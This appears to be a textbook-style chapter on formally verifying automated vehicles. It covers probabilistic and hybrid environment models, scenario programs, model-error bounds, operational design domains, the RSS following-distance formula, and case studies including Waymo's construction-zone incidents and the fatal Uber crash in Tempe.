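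Over-approximation causes false alarms. Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s past people on the pavement. The pedestrian model lets anyone at the kerb step out at any moment, and the car needs 35 metres to stop, so the tool will find a collision on every street with a pavement. To avoid hitting someone who steps out five metres ahead, the car could go no faster than 5.8 m/s (21 km/h), and the limit falls towards zero as that distance shrinks. Some of these counterexamples are realistic, because people do sometimes step out without looking, but a car that allowed for all of them could hardly drive through a town. Developers could add the constraint that nobody enters the lane less than 35 metres ahead of a moving car. The tool would then return "yes", but the result would depend on an assumption that is sometimes false. The developers actually believe that such behaviour is rare, which a nondeterministic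 model cannot express.

### Probabilities and intervals

A Markov chain gives each state a probability distribution over next states, which depends only on the current state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a state can offer several actions, each with its own distribution, but the model doesn't specify how likely each action is. Seshia and colleagues recommend combining the two in this way, using probabilities where developers can estimate them reliably and leaving choices open elsewhere. A tool then computes the probability that the property φ holds under the worst-case choices.

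The over-approximation argument does not apply to these probabilities. Two Markov chains could model the same street, with a pedestrian stepping out with probability one in a million per step in the first and one in ten in the second. Both chains allow the same traces, so if one contains every real trace, the other does too. But they give very different collision probabilities, so a chain can contain every real trace and still give the wrong probability.

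An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If every range contains the true value, the lowest probability of φ over all values in the ranges and all choices is a lower bound on the true probability of φ.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) modeled a neural network that detects obstacles in camera images for emergency braking. They divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and counted how often the network detected the obstacle in each. They replaced each frequency with a confidence interval, then used a curve fitted to all the data to widen the interval to allow for variation in the detection rate within the bin.

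The intervals can greatly affect the estimated chance of failure. If a network detects the obstacle in 90 of 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 0.82 to 0.95. Suppose the car needs at least one detection in three images. The network misses the obstacle in all three 0.1% of the time if its detection rate is 0.90, but more than 0.5% of the time if the rate is 0.82.

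Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator with the YOLO11 object detector. They built the models from 181,000 detection results and then ran 500 approaches from 50 metres at 20 m/s, 330 of which ended in a crash. Their interval model contained the measured probability of safety at every bin width they tried. Models that used the plain frequencies did not contain it at any width, and models that used confidence intervals without the extra widening contained it only when the bins were narrow.

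The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve varies within each bin at least as much as the true detection rate does, which mostly held in the tests. The model also draws each detection independently, with a probability that depends only on the car's state, so it doesn't account for a single factor, such as a child's unusual clothing, causing many misses in a row.

### Modelling people

People are hard to model either way, because a nondeterministic model of a driver allows far too many behaviors and a probabilistic one needs numbers that vary from person to person. Seshia and colleagues propose that experts choose the model's structure, developers fit it to data before deployment, and the system keep updating it while running. They insist that the model include any uncertainty in what it has learned, so that the verification tool accounts for it. Researchers have already built driver models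 from experiments in driving simulators.

A model of the environment can be wrong even with more data, because people change their behavior in response to the system. If pedestrians learn that automated cars always brake for them, they may step into the road more often, and the probabilities of this that developers measured around human drivers would then be too low.

### Hybrid models

Both kinds of model move in steps, but cars move continuously. A hybrid model combines differential equations for motion with discrete switches between modes. For the braking car, let g be the gap to a stationary obstacle and v the speed:

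| Mode | Gap | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising | shrinks at rate v | constant |
| Braking | shrinks at rate v | falls at rate b, where b is at least 8 m/s² and may vary |
| Stopped | constant | zero |

The model switches from cruising to braking at most 0.5 seconds after the network's report. It is also nondeterministic because it does not specify the exact delay or how b varies.

A short proof can cover all the infinitely many ways of braking. Consider the quantity g − v²/16. While the car brakes, g changes at the rate −v and v²/16 changes at the rate −vb/8, so the whole quantity changes at the rate

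−v + vb/8 = v(b/8 − 1)

which is never negative when b is at least 8. The quantity therefore never decreases. If the car begins to brake at 20 m/s with a gap of at least 25 metres, g − v²/16 starts at zero or more and stays there. At the moment of contact g would be zero, so v would have to be zero as well. The car cannot touch the obstacle while it is moving.

Engineers can prove properties of such systems with tools like KeYmaera X and Verse. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) note in *ScenicProver* that these tools have limited ability to represent complex environments and learned components. The proof above does not cover rain or the camera's images.

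### Scenario programs

Scenic is a programming language for describing operating environments. A program specifies which objects are present, where they are and how they behave, and it can make any of these details random. *Scenic* (2020) defines the meaning of a program as a probability distribution over scenes, so a program is a mathematical model of the environment.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used Scenic to describe a car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. Three lines of their program set the pedestrian's timing:

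```
with startDelay (7, 15),
with walkDistance (4, 7),
with hesitateTime (1, 3)
```

Each pair of numbers is a range from which Scenic picks a value, with all values equally likely. The pedestrian waits 7 to 15 seconds, walks 4 to 7 metres and hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds. The walking speed is always 1 m/s, so the model does not include running pedestrians. Programs can also give ranges for the car's target speed and braking force, as *ScenicRules* (2026) describes. They can run in several driving simulators.

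The simulator limits what anyone can prove. In the framework of Vin and colleagues, a Scenic program supplies the starting scene and a simulator supplies each later state. The framework assumes only that engineers can run the simulator, which may have hidden variables and may behave randomly. No tool can then check all its traces, so engineers sample some of them. They can look for failures or use statistical model checking to estimate the probability that φ holds. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate this probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

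That estimate applies to the simulator and the distribution in the program. Testers may make every delay between 7 and 15 seconds equally likely because they want to try them all, not because real pedestrians behave that way.

### Learned simulators

Developers can also train a neural network, often called a world model, on recordings to predict what will happen next. It can learn regularities in traffic that nobody would think to write down, which should help with unknown variables and human behaviour.

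*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that a safety argument needs more than good prediction. It also needs assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal dependencies, which are usually not part of the learned model. For example, a model may learn from driving recordings that collisions are more common in poor visibility. Engineers can't infer from this how safe a particular car would be if its visibility got worse, because the recordings may also differ in other ways, such as how fast people drove.

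Zou's argument is conceptual and comes with no measurements, but it agrees with what the over-approximation argument requires. Unless someone can show that a learned simulator produces every trace the world can, or bound the errors in its probabilities, a "yes" from it proves nothing about the road. A failure that it finds can still be valuable, because engineers can try to reproduce it on a test track. (Proposals for general-purpose AI rely on world models much more heavily; see "Formal guarantees for general-purpose AI".)

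### Separate models for light and dark

A probabilistic model built from plenty of data can still be misleading if it averages over conditions that should be modelled separately. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, using TaxiNet, a neural network developed by Boeing for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing, and a controller uses these estimates to steer.

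Watson and colleagues split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. It also made different kinds of errors in the two sets. In dark images of an aircraft that was centred and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet reported both position and heading correctly 499 times, but 621 times it reported that the aircraft was centred and turned to one side.

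They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. A further state, error, means that the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course, and the model never leaves it. For each lighting condition they built a Markov chain:

1. For each state, count how often TaxiNet gives each possible answer in images taken in that state and that light.
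2. Work out how the controller responds to each answer and which state the aircraft reaches as a result.
3. Add up the frequencies of all answers that lead to the same next state. The total is the probability of moving there.

A scenario is one lighting condition lasting a fixed number of steps, here 20. Its summary is a pair (A, b). The entry b(s) is the probability of reaching the error state during the scenario if the aircraft starts in s, and A(s, s′) is the probability of getting through the scenario and ending in s′. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

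(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂)

because the aircraft either fails in the first scenario or gets through it to some state and fails in the second. Watson and colleagues give a small example with two ordinary states. From state 1, the system ends in state 1 with probability 0.6, in state 2 with probability 0.2 and in error with probability 0.2. From state 2, the corresponding figures are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If the scenario happens twice, the probability of failure from state 1 is

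0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

and from state 2 it is 0.21. Computing the summaries for TaxiNet took about 80 seconds, after which any sequence of scenarios needed very little extra work. Without summaries, the standard tool PRISM needed 482 seconds for a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios.

The table gives the worst-case probability of error over two scenarios. Each starting condition holds with probability at least 90%, and the remaining 10% can be as unfavourable as possible.

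| Lighting | Starts centred and straight | Starts near the centre | Starts at the far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

The pooled model selects bright or dark lighting again at every step, in proportion to the number of images of each. For an aircraft that starts centred and straight, its estimate is ten times the correct value in good light and little more than half the correct value in the dark.

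A simpler case shows how this happens. Suppose a system fails with probability 0.001 per step in light and 0.02 in the dark. A pooled model that weights the two evenly has a failure probability of 0.0105 per step, and over 20 steps it predicts

1 − (1 − 0.0105)²⁰ ≈ 19%

Twenty steps in the dark give 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%, and 20 steps in light give about 2%. The 19% would apply only if conditions switched at random between day and night at every step, which doesn't happen when an aircraft taxis.

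Developers often don't know the order of conditions in advance, so Watson and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any order. Suppose that each scenario fails with probability at most ε from any starting distribution that meets some condition C, and that the aircraft's distribution meets C again after every scenario it completes without failing. Then k scenarios in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark periods, they found a suitable C with ε = 0.306. The bound is then 52% after two scenarios and 84% after five (100 steps), which is too high to be of much use. In bright light only, a stricter C gives ε = 0.01 and a bound of 4.9% after five scenarios. A developer who can keep the aircraft off dark taxiways therefore has good reason to exclude them from the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system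 is designed to operate.

Their other case study, a small simulated race car that detects walls with a laser scanner, also had one bad condition, left turns. Starting centred and straight, the car failed with probability up to 34% over four left turns, 7% over four right turns and zero over four straights. The smallest ε they found for any order of segments was 0.74, which fell to 0.13 without left turns.

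Watson and colleagues advise taking the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because their models are coarse. In these models, TaxiNet's outputs depend only on the lighting and on which of the 15 states the aircraft is in. The summaries also use plain frequencies, which failed in the tests by Cleaveland and colleagues. The bounds therefore hold for the Markov chains, but the real aircraft could do better or worse.

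### Reusing simulations of short scenarios

Watson and colleagues could multiply matrices because their models had few states, but a driving simulator has far too many. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) instead simulate four short scenarios separately (a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve) and combine the results to estimate what would happen on longer routes that they have never simulated.

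The main difficulty is that cars arriving from a straight road have a different mix of positions and speeds than cars starting in a separate simulation of the intersection. The method corrects for this by weighting the intersection runs. If a certain position and speed is twice as common among arriving cars as among simulated starts, the runs that start that way count double. This works only if the simulated starts cover the positions and speeds at which cars arrive.

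Pomalapally and colleagues tested their method on seven routes and four specifications, such as never staying below a certain speed for more than three steps in a row. In 15 minutes, it generated on average 14.6 times as many traces as direct simulation of each route. Its estimates differed from its own results with a larger sample by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.039 for direct simulation. The advantage was greatest on the slowest routes, where direct simulation completed as few as 20 runs.

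These averages compare each method with itself, so they don't measure any bias in the weighting. With the larger samples, the two methods' estimates differed by 0.039 on average. The largest gap was 0.1162, where the new method estimated a probability of 0.4262 and direct simulation gave 0.3100. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this to a poor match between how cars leave one segment and how the simulations of the next one start.

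The method is fast because it reuses the same runs for every route. When the four short scenarios shared a single 15-minute budget, the average deviations were nearly equal, at 0.038 and 0.039. The method is therefore most useful to developers who want to assess many routes made of the same parts and can accept errors of several percentage points.

### How model error builds up

Suppose a model is almost right. Whenever model and reality are in matching states, they move to matching states again with probability at least 1 − ε. They then stay matched for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. As long as they match, the real trace looks exactly like a trace of the model. So if every trace of the model satisfies φ for n steps, the real system does so with probability at least

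(1 − ε)ⁿ

This falls quickly for a system that takes ten steps a second:

| Driving time | Steps | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 99.4% | 99.99% |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 69.8% | 99.6% |
| 8 hours | 288,000 | 5.6% | 97.2% |

A model that is wrong once in 100,000 steps sounds excellent, yet after an hour it supports a guarantee of only about 70%.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a more general version for Markov chains. The probability of any property that depends on n steps differs between the two chains by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the model satisfies φ only with probability p, the guaranteed probability is therefore p minus this bound. For example, if the model satisfies φ for an hour with probability 99% and ε is 10⁻⁵, the guarantee is about 69%.

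No better bound than (1 − ε)ⁿ holds in general, because in the worst case every mismatch leads straight to failure. Most real mismatches are milder. In one example, a weather model with ε = 0.001, the bound allowed an error of 0.003 in a three-day forecast, but the actual error was 0.0004. A car that brakes slightly late in one step can brake harder in the next. But engineers who want to claim more than (1 − ε)ⁿ have to show that the system recovers from mismatches, which they can't do from ε alone.

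How ε is measured also matters. Bian and Abate considered a weaker definition from earlier work, which compares only the probabilities of certain groups of next states. A chain of states can then count as a single group because each is close to its neighbour, even if the two ends behave in opposite ways. They constructed a case in which two states counted as close for any chosen ε, but one was certain to reach a given state within two steps and the other was certain not to.

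ε is hard to estimate from test drives. Observing no mismatch in 300,000 independent steps, about eight hours of driving, would support a value of 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence. But successive steps of one drive are not independent, and the bound requires ε to hold in every state the car may reach, including states that never occurred in the test drives.

### Checking a model against reality

How engineers can test a model of the environment depends on its form. For a nondeterministic model, they can record real drives and check whether the model allows each one. A single drive that the model doesn't allow refutes premise 1, though allowed drives can't prove it, however many there are. For an interval model, engineers can check whether new data fall within the ranges. For a simulator, they can run the same test in simulation and on a track and compare the results.

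Fremont and colleagues tested a scenario with a hesitating pedestrian both in simulation and with a real car. They built a detailed digital copy of a test site in California and ran 1,294 simulations, requiring the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. About 2% of the simulations failed this requirement. They then chose seven of the simulated cases and carried out 23 runs of them in total at the site, using a car running the open-source driving software Apollo and a dummy on a moving platform.

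| Result in simulation | Track runs | Same result on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, including marginal cases | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. Only about 2% of the simulations had failed, so five real failures in eight runs suggests that the simulator was good at identifying cases likely to fail on the track. It predicted distances much less reliably. In one case that was safe in simulation, the closest approach was 5.85 metres in the simulator but 1.94 metres on the track. In another, the closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across five track runs.

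To measure the mismatch, Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four of the track runs using the timings recorded on the track. They compared the simulated and real paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two paths in space or time. If engineers had a limit on this deviation for all runs, they could show that a property holds in reality by checking that it holds in simulation with a large enough margin. The average deviations for the four runs were between 5 and 11 metres or seconds. In simulation, the closest approach was under 6 metres in all seven chosen cases, so allowing for a deviation of 5 metres would leave less than the required 2.5 metres. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

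Part of the mismatch arose because the platform couldn't start automatically, so someone had to start it by hand when a timer ran out. The driving software also contributed. When Fremont and colleagues ran a simulation five times with identical settings, the car's paths still differed by an average of between 1.1 and 3.7 on the same measure.

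## The operational design domain and the assumptions developers must state

Every environment model covers only some roads, weather and traffic. Developers of automated vehicles use an operational design domain, or ODD, to state which conditions they mean to cover. The usual definition comes from SAE J3016, in which the engineering society SAE International also defines the levels of driving automation. The 2018 edition, as quoted by the vehicle software standards association ASAM, defines an ODD as the conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function", including limits on weather, place and time of day and any features that the road or traffic must have or lack.

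### Writing a domain down

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides a vocabulary for describing ODDs. Its main headings are scenery (everything with a fixed location, such as roads and traffic lights), environmental conditions (such as weather, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). The standard is mainly for systems at level 3, where a person must take over when prompted, and level 4, where the car needs no help within its domain. A level 5 car could drive anywhere, so its domain has no limits. BSI (2025), the British standards body, has rewritten its older taxonomy as a guide to applying the ISO one.

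In logical terms, an ODD is a condition that is either true or false of any set of circumstances c. If E(c) is the environment model for those circumstances, a proof for the whole domain establishes that

for every c: ODD(c) ⇒ S ∥ E(c) ⊨ φ

and nothing about circumstances in which ODD(c) is false. ISO has a separate name, target operational domain, for the conditions in the place where the vehicle will actually work. It acknowledges that in practice no ODD will cover everything that can occur there, so the car also needs a fallback for the rest.

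Under ISO's rules, a developer who includes a broad attribute also includes everything the standard lists under it. A developer who writes "rainfall" therefore has to prove that the system can handle a cloudburst. If the system can handle only light rain, the developer has to write "less than 2.5 mm per hour". Limits can also depend on each other. In ISO's example, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.

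The braking car needs a rule like this, because it can stop within 35 metres from 72 km/h on a dry road but only from 53 km/h on a wet one. Its rule should refer to the wetness of the road rather than to rainfall, because otherwise the car could speed up as soon as the rain stopped, while the road was still wet.

### Training data, environment model and intended use

Developers choose the ODD, whereas the distribution of the training data depends on what they happened to record. Suppose the ODD includes fog, but only one training image in a thousand shows any. A network that misread every foggy image could still be right on 99.9% of images drawn from the same distribution, so a low overall error rate doesn't show that the network works throughout its ODD. The training data may also contain snow that the ODD excludes, and training on it doesn't add snow to the ODD.

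The environment model contains more than the ODD because it describes behaviour. An ODD may include streets with pedestrians without specifying how fast the pedestrians move. One developer could then verify a car against pedestrians who always walk at 1 m/s, and another against pedestrians who may run at 3 m/s in any direction. Both would have a proof for the same ODD, but the second would be much more useful because it covers more pedestrian behaviour.

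Intended use concerns what the system is for and who uses it. A driverless taxi designed for adults may carry a seven-year-old alone, on the same roads and in the same weather as any other passenger. The ODD has not changed, but the developers may have assumed that the passenger can read a message on a screen and get out in an emergency. ISO also leaves the role of a human driver or dispatcher out of the ODD, although it says those people should be able to understand the ODD's limits.

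In the notation W, Spec ⊢ R, the conditions in an ODD belong to W along with all the other assumptions. A developer can make these conditions true by restricting where the car drives, but can't do the same for most other assumptions, such as that the driver ahead will brake gently. Guidance from the University of York requires evidence that the car is safe within the defined conditions, detects when they stop holding, and then reaches a safe state. Developers who can't provide enough evidence may have to restrict the domain further. This makes it easier to show that the car is safe within the domain, but each restriction adds a boundary that the car has to detect.

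### A motorway that closes during the journey

Suppose a car joins an open motorway, and ten minutes later a road crew begins to close its lane. Whether the car has left its ODD depends on how the developer defined the ODD. The vocabulary ISO/TS 14812 (2022), under *operational design domain*, gives the example of a system designed only for freeways in good condition and "not under construction". A car with this ODD has left it. If the developer instead defined the ODD by drawing a boundary on a map, ISO 34503 counts everything inside the boundary as part of the ODD unless the developer explicitly excludes it, so a car whose developer did not exclude roadworks is still in its ODD.

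The second developer has to specify how the car drives through roadworks, including how it follows temporary signs and stays out of closed lanes. The first developer's car has to notice that it is leaving its ODD and stop somewhere safe or hand over to a person (see "Monitoring assumptions during operation"). Both developers must show that their cars can recognise roadworks, which is the part that depends on a neural network. Excluding roadworks from the ODD only removes the need to prove that the car can drive through them.

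"Under construction" also needs a designation in Jackson's sense, a rule for recognising it in the world. A lane could count as under construction from when the crew puts out the first warning sign, from when it places the first cone, or from the start time on its permit. While the crew is laying out cones, the lane is under construction by one of these rules but not by another.

Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove into construction zones in 2026. The company's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), describes six events in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the filing, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority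 to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better perception alone would not correct the second failure, which is a fault in how the rules are ranked. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software on the 3,871 affected systems and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless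 testing (MyNewsLA, 2026, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*). Waymo said that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. The company can still test on freeways with a specialist in the car, but it must show that its cars handle construction zones and emergency scenes safely before it can resume driverless freeway trips.

The order doesn't show whether Waymo's own ODD included construction zones. But the cars can reliably obey an order to stay off freeways, because a map shows which roads are freeways. To obey an order to stay out of construction zones, they would have had to recognize those zones, which they had failed to do in May and November. The broader restriction also rules out all the freeway driving that the cars could do safely.

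### A formula for following distance

Even within its ODD, a car's safety depends on other drivers, so its developers have to state how badly they assume those drivers might behave. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed a way to do this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), turns rules of careful driving into formulas. The best-known formula gives the minimum safe distance to the car ahead when both cars are travelling in the same direction.

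The formula comes from the worst case that the assumptions allow:

1. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can, with deceleration b_lead. It stops after v_lead² / (2·b_lead).
2. The following car needs a response time ρ before it brakes. Until then it may even be speeding up, with acceleration a. It covers v_own·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_own + a·ρ.
3. It then brakes with a deceleration of at least b_own, and needs at most another (v_own + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) to stop.

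The required distance is what the following car covers minus what the car ahead covers:

d = v_own·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_own + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_lead² / (2·b_lead)

or zero if this is negative. Let both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the following car and 8 m/s² for the car ahead. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

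This is almost exactly the two-second gap that many drivers learn to keep. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different distances:

| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| The car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The response takes 1 s | 56.5 m |
| The following car always brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |

Suppose the developer assumes that the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s² at most, but it brakes at 10 m/s². The car behind is then five metres too close. If everything else is at its assumed limit, the car behind hits the car ahead at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h), even though it did what its specification required.

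RSS defines similar conditions for cutting in, giving way and driving past places where someone may be hidden. A car in a dangerous position must respond in a prescribed way, which in this case means braking until the distance is safe again. If all road users follow the rules and the assumptions hold, there are no collisions. If somebody else breaks them, the RSS car may still be in a collision but should not cause it. This requirement, which gives Responsibility-Sensitive Safety its name, is weaker than requiring that the car hit nobody.

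Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined the assumptions behind the distance formula. Slopes, bends, tyres and road surfaces affect braking, and these conditions can change while a car is braking, for instance when it reaches a patch of ice. Allowing for the worst combination can make the required distance impractically long.

They also found that the formula can miss a collision that happens while the cars are still braking, because it compares only where they stop. Suppose the following car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the car ahead travels at 20 m/s and can brake only at 4 m/s². With no response time, the formula gives 6.25 metres. But the following car initially closes the gap at 10 m/s and would hit the car ahead after about 0.7 seconds. It needs 12.5 metres to avoid a collision. The original formula is correct as long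 as the car ahead can brake at least as hard as b_own, so developers should state this assumption along with the others.

### IEEE 2846 and what is reasonably foreseeable

Other safety models need assumptions similar to those in RSS. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the minimum set of assumptions that such models must consider. For common driving situations, it identifies which properties of other road users need a bound, including speed, acceleration, braking, sideways movement, changes of heading and response time. When a parked van blocks the view, for example, a model needs an assumption about how fast somebody could emerge from behind it.

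The standard requires developers to state their assumptions but lets them choose the values. For example, a developer using RSS has to state b_lead but may set it to 8 or 10 m/s², so two cars can follow the standard and keep different distances. The assumptions have to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", and people disagree about what that includes.

One view is that developers should cover anything that people are known to do, because a fleet meets far more rare events than any one driver. Something that happens to a driver once in 50 years happens to a fleet of a million cars about 20,000 times a year, if each car drives as far as that driver. The developer can predict this number, so it would be odd to call the event unforeseeable.

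The opposing view is that nobody could drive under those assumptions. A car that allowed for every oncoming driver who might swerve across the line could not use two-lane roads, and one that allowed for every pedestrian at the kerb who might step out could not drive through towns. Even in milder cases, very cautious assumptions cause problems, because other drivers move into long gaps and the car then has to brake to open a new one.

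Much of the disagreement is about the word "reasonably". If it refers only to how often something happens, developers can settle the matter with data. But the example of the swerving driver suggests that it also depends on the burden of guarding against the behaviour. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, and developers have a stake in the answer, so it seems unwise to leave it to them alone.

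UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, prohibits the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For a car that cuts in ahead, its guidance describes a competent and careful human driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, reacts 0.75 seconds later and brakes at up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If this driver could have avoided the collision, the system should too. This makes "preventable" exact enough to test, but it also sets the standard at the level of a competent human driver, although a machine may be able to react faster.

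### A list of assumptions to state

Other road users are only one source of assumptions. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that developers document the assumptions of each learned component, including those about sensor quality, environmental conditions, limits on delay, shifts in the data and the ODD. In their view, a perception component that reports a pedestrian should also give its uncertainty and the conditions in which its reports remain reliable.

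Keeping all the assumptions in one list helps. Zou warns that perception models, planners, simulators, monitors and safety cases may each contain a different interpretation of the operating limits. For example, if the simulator lets the car ahead brake at 10 m/s² and the planner allows for only 8, the planner keeps too short a distance, though the reverse mismatch does no harm.

The table gives an example of each kind of assumption for the braking car. Except for those introduced earlier, the numbers are only illustrations.

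| Subject | Example | How to quantify it | Evidence | Can the car monitor it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical conditions | Full braking slows the car by at least 8 m/s² | Lowest deceleration for each type of surface | Braking tests with worn tyres and a full load | Partly: wheel slip reveals poor grip, but mostly during braking |
| Other agents | The car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Upper limit, and the share of hard stops that exceed it | Traffic recordings and brake tests of cars on sale | Only once it happens, which may be too late |
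| Sensors | The camera delivers ten usable images a second | Frame rate, contrast and longest run of misses | Tests in rain, darkness and low sun | Frame rate, yes; missed objects, only if another sensor detects them |
| Computing platform | The network finishes within 100 ms of each image | Worst-case running time and hardware faults per hour | Timing analysis and deliberately introduced faults | Yes, with an independent timer |
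| Adversaries | Nobody can send false commands to the brakes | The attacker's access, knowledge and resources | Security analysis and attempted break-ins | Partly: the car can reject unsigned commands, but not ones signed with a stolen key |
| Operators | A safety driver takes over within 2 s of an alert | Response time that 99% of drivers achieve | Trials lasting a whole shift | Partly: a camera can track gaze, but not attention |
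| Data | Test images come from the same distribution as images on the road | Error rate for each condition in the ODD | New recordings from the area of deployment | Partly: a detector can flag unusual images but will miss some |
| Time horizon | The guarantee covers one hour of driving and a year between brake services | Hours, steps or kilometres | Wear tests and bounds on accumulated model error | Yes, with a clock and a service record |
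| Later updates | The car runs the software that the developers analysed | Exact version of every program and network | Repeated proofs and tests after each change | Yes, by checking versions at start-up |

An analysis also depends on its trusted computing base, which is the software and hardware that produced the analysis and that run the proved program (see "Checking that a specification says what was meant").

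Developers still need to weigh each number in the third column against how often the system will rely on it. Suppose they record 3,000 independent emergency stops by other cars, none of them harder than 8 m/s². As with the 3,000 test images, the true share of harder stops could be as high as 0.1%. A fleet that encounters 100,000 emergency stops a year by cars ahead of it could then encounter 100 that exceed the assumed limit. Whether these lead to collisions depends on how much extra distance the fleet's cars keep.

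Developers have to state what an attacker can do without assigning probabilities to the attacker's choices, as in a nondeterministic model. A sticker that makes a network misread a sign may be extremely unlikely to appear by accident, but an attacker can put it there on purpose. An error rate measured on ordinary signs therefore doesn't show how often the network will fail under attack.

The rows also depend on one another. A software update that installs a larger network to improve recognition in fog may cause the system to miss the 100 ms deadline. Developers who repeat only the accuracy tests after the update will not notice the missed deadline. They should therefore record the software version that each piece of evidence applies to.

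### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the system did.

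The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at 44 mph (19.7 m/s), so it was about 110 metres away. With the reaction time and brakes assumed for the braking car, it could have stopped in 34 metres. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her previous positions to predict where she was going. It therefore failed to predict that Herzberg, who had been moving steadily across the road, would continue into the car's path.

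Uber's developers had not designed the system to consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Written as an assumption, this would be:

always (a pedestrian is crossing the road ⇒ there is a crosswalk nearby)

Negating each assumption, as van Lamsweerde advises, exposes the problem. The negation here is that somebody is crossing away from a crosswalk, which is both common and dangerous. About three-quarters of the pedestrians killed on US roads die away from intersections. Reviewers could have caught this error without a verification tool if the assumption had been written down.

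A second assumption concerned the operator. With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake as hard as possible. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to be off while Uber's system was driving. Braking at 7 m/s² with 1.2 seconds left would not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the speed from about 19 m/s to about 8 m/s. The car struck Herzberg at 39 mph (17 m/s).

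This design relied on the operator to watch the road and intervene. She was looking at a phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to address complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. The other contributing factors it listed included Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

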